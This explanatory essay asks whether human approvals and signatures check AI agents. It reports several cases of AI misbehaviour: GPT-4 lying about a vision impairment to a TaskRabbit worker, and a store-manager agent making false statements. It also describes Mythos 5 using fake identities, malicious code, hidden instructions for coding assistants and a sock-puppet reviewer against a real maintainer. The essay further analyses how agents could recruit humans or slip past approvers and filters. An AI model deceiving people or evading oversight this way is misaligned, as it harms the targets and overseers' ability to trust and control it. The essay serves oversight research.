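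California's law mostly protects the meaning of a title, so a chatbot can answer a medical question as long as it doesn't pose as a doctor. Illinois's law reserves the activity itself for people. Better models wouldn't change what Illinois requires, but they could make the law's drawbacks look larger, because patients would be giving up a better service.

### Professionals who sign in bulk

A rule that requires a professional's signature does little if one person can sign thousands of documents without reading them. Debt collection provides a precedent from before modern AI. In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that had filed more than 350,000 collection lawsuits in about four years. The bureau alleged that one lawyer had signed over 130,000 of them in two years. A lawyer who worked on nothing else for eight hours a day,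 250 days a year, would have had less than two minutes on average for each lawsuit.

The firm and its partners later agreed to pay a $3.1 million penalty, or about $9 for each lawsuit, which a firm could treat as a business expense. In a similar case in New Jersey, a federal judge found in 2014 that a lawyer had spent about four seconds reviewing a complaint before it went out under his name. The judge held that this was misleading because a lawyer's signature implies meaningful involvement, though an appeals court later sent the case back over whether the debtor had standing to sue.

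Mortgage companies and their contractors did the same with sworn statements and notarized documents. An employee of GMAC Mortgage admitted to signing around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without personally checking the facts. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, went further by having employees forge signatures. Her company produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarized documents, and in 2013 a federal judge sentenced her to five years in prison. Requiring a notary didn't prevent any of this, because the notaries took part in producing the documents.

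Courts have held lawyers responsible for AI's errors, much as they would for a careless assistant's. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the resulting filing without checking it. The filing cited court decisions that didn't exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material that AI had invented, although many came from people without lawyers.

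Invented court cases are unusually easy to catch because opposing lawyers can look them up. A lawyer would rarely be fined for a weak but plausible argument, and a doctor would rarely be fined for approving a prescription without reading it if the patient stayed well. Enforcement is therefore a poor measure of how often professionals sign work they haven't checked.

Utah's third phase would legalize a version of this practice. If a doctor's name went on 10,000 AI renewals a month, reviewers would have to examine only 500 to 1,000 of them. That may be safe if the system works, and it is more honest than pretending someone read them all. But the signature would mean that the doctor vouches for a system, which is closer to what a company's seal means in the EU.

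### Protecting patients or protecting incomes?

Defenders of licensing think it protects the public by ensuring that the person answerable has something to lose. The Hyatt case fits this view, but the debt-collection cases fit it less well because the signers had licences to lose and signed anyway.

Critics think professions mainly protect their income, and will give way once an insurer can carry the risk. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing partly supports this view. It found that licensing raised prices and that most research did not find improvements in quality or safety, though quality is hard to measure. Much of that research covered work less dangerous than designing bridges.

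Prescription refills are a poor example for critics who think doctors' main concern is money. Doctronic's proposal describes refills as a drain on doctors' time and a cause of burnout, so doctors should be glad to lose the work if the critics are right. They could lose more income to systems like Nolla's, which can replace a paid first visit. If medical boards accepted AI refills but fought equally safe AI diagnoses, the critics' explanation would be more convincing.

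Agreement rates can't show whether the AI's prescription renewals are safe, because a doctor and an AI can agree on a bad decision. Utah would need to randomly assign patients to renewals by the AI or by ordinary clinicians, then compare hospital visits, harmful drug interactions and missed laboratory tests. This would have to happen in a phase when no doctor approves the AI's decisions beforehand. Independent reviewers should assess the harm without knowing which group a patient was in.

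The pilot would also have to be much larger. If *n* patients complete a trial and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's original first two phases, that limit is 0.24%, or about one in 400. To show that serious harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 patients with no cases of serious harm.

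Good health outcomes would resolve the Utah board's objection about clinical judgment, but not the concern about accountability. To assess accountability, Utah should record how many injured patients received compensation, how long it took and whether the insurer, the company or the named doctor paid. It could then allow some renewals without a doctor's name, backed only by the company's insurance. The doctor's signature would add little to a routine refill if patients were just as safe without it and injured patients were compensated just as reliably. It would be worth keeping, even for work that the AI does better than a doctor, if companies became less careful once no doctor had a licence at stake.

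## People hired or persuaded to do the human step

Some steps that stop an AI agent, such as solving a CAPTCHA or clicking "approve", take a person only a few seconds. An agent that can't do the step itself might pay someone to do it, whether or not that person knows the client is an AI. Hiring someone works if almost anyone can do the step, but if only one employee can release a payment, the agent has to persuade that employee.

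### What happened on TaskRabbit

The best-known case is the 2023 test in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA. ARC Evals, which ran the test, reports in *The TaskRabbit example* that its researchers told the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email account and a debit card with $250 on it.

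GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen. GPT-4 offered the worker $20, and the worker opened the account after asking only which email address to use. But logging in required another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 planned to have a second copy of itself solve it. A researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to the worker.

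After solving one CAPTCHA, the worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. The worker solved another CAPTCHA and received a five-star review and a tip, but the CAPTCHA expired before GPT-4 could use the answer.

Boing Boing (2023) told the story as if hiring someone had been GPT-4's own idea, and the article's list of steps doesn't mention a researcher. Vice did mention the evaluators' overall conclusion that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself. In their next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the evaluators, who later renamed themselves METR, stopped helping agents that got stuck.

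The test is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could find and pay a helper on its own. It is better evidence that a worker may help despite suspecting something odd, as this one did. Agents can now operate a browser themselves, so in a similar test today, the most important things researchers would provide are the account and the money.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened in early February 2026, lets agents hire people openly. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. The agents usually work for a company or developer that has connected them to the site.

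The platform reports a large number of sign-ups, but many of these people may never have done any work. The founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 by July. When the platform claimed over 70,000 people, researchers found only 83 visible profiles, and there were about 70 agents to hire them (Landes (2026), in *Rent-a-Human*).

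Nobody appears to have published an independent count of completed tasks, and the anecdotes are discouraging. Thirty people applied for a $40 post office pickup, but it remained undone. A reporter earned nothing from two days on RentAHuman (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026). Workers were willing in both cases, so the problem seems to have been a lack of agents that could turn an application into a finished job.

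The tasks were also mostly harmless. One agent offered $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it. Other tasks were to check that a shop existed or to film an ordinary hour. These offers suggest that many people don't mind working for an AI, but they don't show what someone would charge to open a bank account for one.

What a helper charges would probably depend on what they could lose. Passing on a phone code carries very little risk. But a helper who opens an account in their own name becomes accountable for it, much like someone who lends their name to a company. They could lose access to banking, or face prosecution if the agent used the account for fraud.

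### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, opened a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna. According to AI Directory, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a company credit card, a phone and access to security cameras. It chose the stock and prices, found contractors on Yelp, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees.

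SFist (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants during their interviews that an AI would be their boss. They took the jobs, but nobody knows how many would have withdrawn if told. At a café that Andon Labs runs the same way, another agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications and made job offers, according to Fortune (2026).

People handled most of the steps with legal consequences. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, helped with permits and legally employs the staff, whose pay is guaranteed. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, although the law required a human notary.

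Luna also forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, but persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute. It mistakenly tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's country menu. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies the shop as an AI incident because of Luna's false statements and its surveillance of staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice 13 days after the start, mentions suppliers who stopped replying.

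Better models may stop making the scheduling mistakes, but an agent with no sponsor would still have no company through which to employ people. It could hire freelancers for one job at a time. Luna's employees accepted legal jobs with a real employer, which is weak evidence of what people would do for a client that offered neither legal work nor a real employer.

### How an agent tried to fool a software maintainer

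An agent can't hire a stranger to merge code into someone else's project, because only the project's maintainers can approve the merge. In a July 2026 test, Mythos 5 created fake identities on GitHub, which accidentally showed how an agent might try to persuade a maintainer.

AISI ran two simulated hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including some aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistakenly concluded that a real GitHub project was connected to its simulated target. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the domain of the project developer's email address had appeared in the test network's records.

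The agent submitted malicious code to the project under a false identity. It emailed the maintainers under other invented names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the malware and warned the maintainer publicly. The agent edited the code to look harmless and denied the accusation. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the review a few minutes after its own reply so the two would not look coordinated.

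Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to during the test. He also asked Claude to help evaluate the code, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the code.

AISI had switched off the models' usual safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its rules. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it described the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

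### The October analyses

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

AISI investigated whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers returned to the point just before the agent submitted the code, edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let it continue in a simulation.

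After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its recorded reasoning showed that the main obstacle was practical. In one trial, it couldn't find a way to send email and couldn't get past the CAPTCHA to create a GitHub account. A sign-up check can therefore protect people from an agent's persuasion by preventing the agent from contacting them.

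The later Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in only 0.3% of trials. But newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their behaviour. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

These simulations measure how often models try to deceive people. No real maintainers took part, so the simulations can't show how often maintainers would give in.

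### Two deceptions that worked

Human attackers have used similar methods with more success. XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one developer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which investigators think were probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin had said that he had mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions containing a hidden backdoor.

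Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should have. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few widely used stable ones. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

In the other case, fraudsters targeted the engineering company Arup. Early in 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

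| Case | What the deceivers used | Time spent | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Real improvements to the software and pressure from other accounts | More than two years | An outside engineer, after the harmful release |
| Arup | A message and a fake video meeting | Days rather than years | The employee, after the money had gone |
| AISI's test | False identities, emails and a fake reviewer | About a day and a half | An outside student, before the maintainer approved the code |

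The XZ case is closest to AISI's. In both, several accounts that looked independent pressured the person who controlled the project. But Jia Tan spent years earning Collin's trust, while the agent asked a stranger to accept its code immediately. An agent could use the slower method on hundreds of projects at the same time, if it could run for two years without anyone shutting it down.

The Arup employee was suspicious at first but accepted the video call as proof that the request was real. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would have been a better check, because a convincing fake doesn't give the caller control of the chief's phone.

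### Experiments that measure what people do

Experiments that record people's actions are more useful here than most research on AI persuasion, which measures self-reported changes in opinion. Those changes are a poor guide to whether someone would approve a payment.

Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in 2024. For one group, AI models researched each person online and wrote a personal message, and 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while generic ones got 12%. The groups averaged about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could easily be 15 or 20 points higher or lower. In a 2025 test that Heiding ran with Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails that chatbots had written. Results vary a lot with the message and the audience.

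In another experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. People chose the persuader's answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 60% of the time when it was a human offered a bonus for succeeding.

These experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they probably understate what AI can now do. They also tested only small requests. A person can click a link in a moment of inattention, and a quiz answer puts only a small bonus at risk, but someone asked to merge code or transfer money usually has time to check.

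### Are people obliging or watchful?

These cases could mean that people are cheap to hire and willing to help, so a check that requires a human barely slows an agent down. The TaskRabbit worker, the 30 applicants for one errand and the Arup employee all fit this reading. The cases could also mean that people notice odd requests, talk about them and refuse, as Demir and the maintainer did.

Both could be true of the same population, because an agent doesn't need most people to agree. Suppose it approaches strangers one at a time. Each agrees with probability *a*, reports the agent with probability *b*, and otherwise ignores it. If a report ends the attempt, the agent's chance of finding a helper first is

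*a* / (*a* + *b*).

People who ignore the request don't affect the agent's chance of success, since it asks someone else. If 2% agree and 1% report it, the agent succeeds two times in three. If 1% agree and 5% report it, it succeeds one time in six. The model underestimates the success rate of agents that can return under a new name after each report, as Mythos 5 tried to do with its second account.

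Helpers also have to stay quiet afterwards. If each one has a 5% chance per month of quitting or talking, an agent has about a 54% chance of keeping a single helper for a year, and about a 16% chance of keeping all three if it depends on three. Hiring people therefore works much better for getting through a single check than for running a secret operation for years.

The evidence favours the first reading for small, harmless-looking steps, but it is much less clear for people who control something valuable. Known cases can't show how often deception succeeds, because they leave out undiscovered deceptions, and maintainers who delete a suspicious request rarely report it. In AISI's case, the warning came from a passer-by who nearly changed his mind, which is less reassuring than a simple refusal would be.

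AI companies and evaluators have begun searching their own records. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing as serious as four incidents it already knew about. AISI's incident was not among those four. These searches help show how often agents try to manipulate people, but not how people usually respond.

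Marketplaces and code-sharing platforms have better data for that. RentAHuman could publish how many tasks workers completed, what each task required and how often workers reported a client. GitHub could count malicious contributions from suspected agents and record how many of them maintainers accepted and who flagged them.

Researchers could fill the remaining gap by having agents offer real workers a series of jobs, with safeguards against harm. The jobs would range from solving a CAPTCHA to receiving a phone code to opening an account in the worker's own name. Researchers would tell a random half of the workers that the client was an AI. If most workers agreed to open the account for $50 and almost nobody reported the offer, human steps that any adult can perform would offer very little protection. If workers solved the CAPTCHA but refused or reported the account request, the checks worth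 keeping would be those that put a helper's own name at risk.

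## Do approvers catch what they should?

An employee who approves payments or code has to answer every request, whereas a stranger can ignore an odd one from an agent. Nearly all the requests are fine and colleagues are waiting, so the approver may not look closely. An agent might therefore get something harmful approved without paying or deceiving anyone.

### Who can approve what

A permission scope rules out a type of action in advance, whereas an approver judges requests one at a time. Four such gates are common inside organisations:

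| Gate | What the approver sees | What stops one party from doing both jobs | Software or habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank payment | The payee, account and amount, but often not the contract behind them | The payment system won't let the login that entered a payment also release it | Software for the two logins, habit for keeping them in separate hands |
| Code review | The changed lines, and usually the results of automatic tests | GitHub doesn't let people approve their own changes | Software if the project requires an approval, otherwise habit |
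| Software release | Usually a summary of the changes and tests | Some release tools can bar whoever started a release from approving it | Either, depending on the team |
| Coding agent's permission prompt | One command or file change | The program around the model waits for the user's answer | Software, until the user turns the prompts off |

Software can check that two accounts are different, but not that different people are using them. A thief or an agent with both logins could enter a payment and then release it. In code review, a developer might tell an agent what to write and then approve the result as if someone else had proposed it, unless the platform treats the developer and the agent as one party.

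### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers tried to take $951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million.

Banks send each other payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network. According to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer, the hackers had installed malware at Bangladesh Bank and obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials. A hardware token was supposed to protect the system, but someone had left it plugged into the server. Oman Observer's *Bangladesh doubts insiders’ role in bank job* reports that at least half a dozen officials shared responsibility for keeping it safe.

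The hackers sent 35 orders on a Thursday evening, when most of the staff in Dhaka had left for the weekend. Several gates then had a chance to stop the money:

1. **Format check:** The New York Fed rejected all 35 orders because they didn't name the banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the names and sent the orders again the same day.
2. **Automatic payment:** The Fed's system paid five of the new orders, worth $101 million. They had the right format and valid credentials, and no employee reviewed them first.
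3. **Sanctions review:** Fed staff held the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million. One reason was the word "Jupiter" in the address of a Philippine bank, because a tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions had the same name. The staff then noticed that the orders looked suspicious.
4. **A spelling mistake:** One of the five payments, for $20 million, was on its way to Sri Lanka when a bank queried a misspelling of "foundation". The money came back.
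5. **A hold in Manila:** The other four payments reached accounts in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) alleges that an employee of the receiving bank reported the transfers and the bank froze the accounts, but that senior managers lifted the hold about 45 minutes later. Most of the money disappeared into casinos.

Reuters' *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) credits Deutsche Bank with querying the misspelling, while Bangladesh Bank credits a bank in Sri Lanka.

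The New York Fed said that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders, according to Fortune (2016). That was true, but a valid credential is weak evidence that anyone at the bank had approved a payment. The orders were also unusual. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none were to individuals. Most of the hackers' orders were to individuals.

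The sanctions review saved far more money than any other check, but partly by luck, since it was meant to catch sanctions violations. Four of the five orders that the Fed paid also contained the word "Jupiter". The Fed asked Bangladesh Bank about those four only after paying them, and the hackers had disabled the printer that would have printed its questions. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) quotes a source close to Bangladesh Bank, who complained that the Fed "paid 5 of them and stopped 30" without being able to explain why.

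The theft is therefore good evidence that people can recognise a fraud when something prompts them to look at it before the money leaves. It gives little reason to think they would have looked unprompted. About ten employees processed payment requests for the Fed's foreign accounts, and most payments went through automatically.

The New York Fed and Bangladesh's central bank added security measures after the theft. By August 2016 they had agreed to withdraw them, according to Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016). Operators may tighten checks after abuse, as defenders of human steps expect, but they can also loosen them within months.

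### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a careful user would also accept 97% of the prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were safe and wanted.

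New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Another summary, by jc-aiwiki, puts the share above 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, cautions that some of these users may be changing a default setting they never liked.

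Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They may be supervising differently, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This can work when the mistake is in a draft, but interrupting an agent after it has deleted a database is too late.

Anthropic measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic AI filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

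The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers would. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome this result, because it was about to make the filter the default. But these caveats would have to explain a very large gap, and they don't obviously explain why the testers got worse during a session.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have had this problem for longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction alerts.

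Many of those overrides are probably correct. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 alerts and found that only 28 were clinically relevant, though the drugs were chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that when overriding becomes a habit, doctors can miss the alerts that would have prevented harm.

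A check's rules make a large difference to how much it stops. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. The software stopped 1% of prescriptions when it only showed a reminder, 54% when doctors had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 97% when they had to revise it. The three rules applied to different problems, so they may not account for the whole difference.

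Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions. If a pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds, the software treated the prescription as approved, which happened in 295 of the reviews. Doctors could overrule a pharmacist's objection by writing down a reason, and did so in 60 of 220 cases. Counting these reviews as approvals by a second professional would overstate how much checking took place.

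### Why people miss rare things

Harmful requests are hard to catch partly because they are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them apart from other objects about as well as when targets were common, but they were more inclined to answer that no target was present. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be overstated.

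These experiments used pictures, and judging a payment or a piece of code is a different task. Few tested targets rarer than one in a hundred, and harmful requests at work may be much rarer than that.

A second approver may catch some of the harmful requests that the first misses. If each misses 30% of them, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But the second person may relax because the first has already approved. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of image searches in which a second searcher helped with rare targets and another in which a second searcher didn't.

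### One harmful request in a thousand

Some invented numbers show how much attention matters. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. The approver recognises it nine times in ten when reading it, but reads only a fifth of requests and approves the rest unseen. The chance of catching the harmful request is

0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If an approver catches 90% of the harmful requests they read, but reads only 200 of 1,000 requests, chosen at random, they have an 18% chance of catching a single harmful one. If software first narrows the 1,000 requests to 50, including the harmful one, and the approver reads all 50, that chance rises to 90% with 150 fewer requests to read.

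This assumes the filter never drops the harmful request. If the filter keeps it with probability *f*, the chance of catching it is 0.9 × *f*. Even a poor filter would help here, because 0.9 × *f* is greater than 0.18 whenever *f* is above 0.2.

Anthropic has published error rates for an early version of its filter, which works in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one then re-examines whatever the quick check flagged. In the product, the filter blocks actions itself, but the same error rates can be used to estimate what would happen if it passed them to a person:

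| Filter | Requests to read per 1,000 | Chance of catching the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 18% |
| Invented filter that never misses | 50 | 90% |
| Anthropic's quick check alone | About 86 | 84% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | About 5 | 75% |

The two Anthropic rows are based on only 52 real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The table also assumes that the approver still recognises 90% of harmful requests. If the approver missed 30%, as people did in Wolfe's experiment, only 70% would be caught even with the perfect filter.

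An attacker who can study the filter could do better than these averages suggest. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past Anthropic's filter. The filter missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### A formality, or too many prompts?

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that human approval of agents' actions is no longer a real safeguard. On this view, approval becomes a formality as the number of requests grows, as it did for the lawyers who signed lawsuits in bulk. Agents will make this worse because they can produce requests far faster than people can read them.

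The usual reply is that organisations can ask for fewer approvals and make each one matter. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. One medical centre, where doctors had received 48 alerts per admission, redesigned its system and cut the number of alerts by 75%. Doctors then accepted the alerts more readily. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found that doctors accepted 63% of alerts that appeared only for patients with particular genes.

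This is good evidence that people engage more when requests are few and relevant, but weaker evidence that they catch more harm. A user may reject a plan because it would produce the wrong feature rather than because it is dangerous, and a doctor can accept an alert without thinking about it.

The pessimists are largely right about routine permission prompts, and Anthropic has acted accordingly. In August 2026 it made the automatic filter the default for most individual and team subscribers. Claude Code now returns to manual approval only if the filter blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the filter for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, he checks what it writes by hand.

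Fewer gates could also leave the approver with little to catch. In Anthropic's experiment, the filter alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the filter had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. A company might still want a person to approve large payments so that somebody is answerable for them, but it shouldn't assume that this person will notice much that the software missed.

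### Testing approvers with planted requests

Approval rates can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show how many of the approved requests were harmful. An organisation could test its approvers by planting requests that look harmful but can't take effect. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. In some countries, screeners who miss too many have to retrain.

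The organisation would randomly assign approvers to see either every request or only those a filter selected. It would plant the test requests before the filter, so the filter's misses counted too, and vary how many ordinary requests each approver received. For each group, it would record how many planted requests got through and how many legitimate ones the approvers refused.

A test should give each approver only one or two planted requests. More would distort the measurement, because Becker and colleagues found that planted targets made people better at finding real ones, provided that the two looked alike. That improvement is a good reason to keep planting requests after the test. About 400 planted requests, spread over several hundred approvers, would measure a catch rate to within five percentage points.

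If approvers caught fewer planted requests as volume grew, and did no better with a filter, approval would be a formality. If approvers with a filter caught most of the planted requests, and still did so a year later, fewer, better approval gates would work. The organisation should also count the planted requests the filter would have stopped by itself, because a high combined catch rate could hide an approver who contributes almost nothing.
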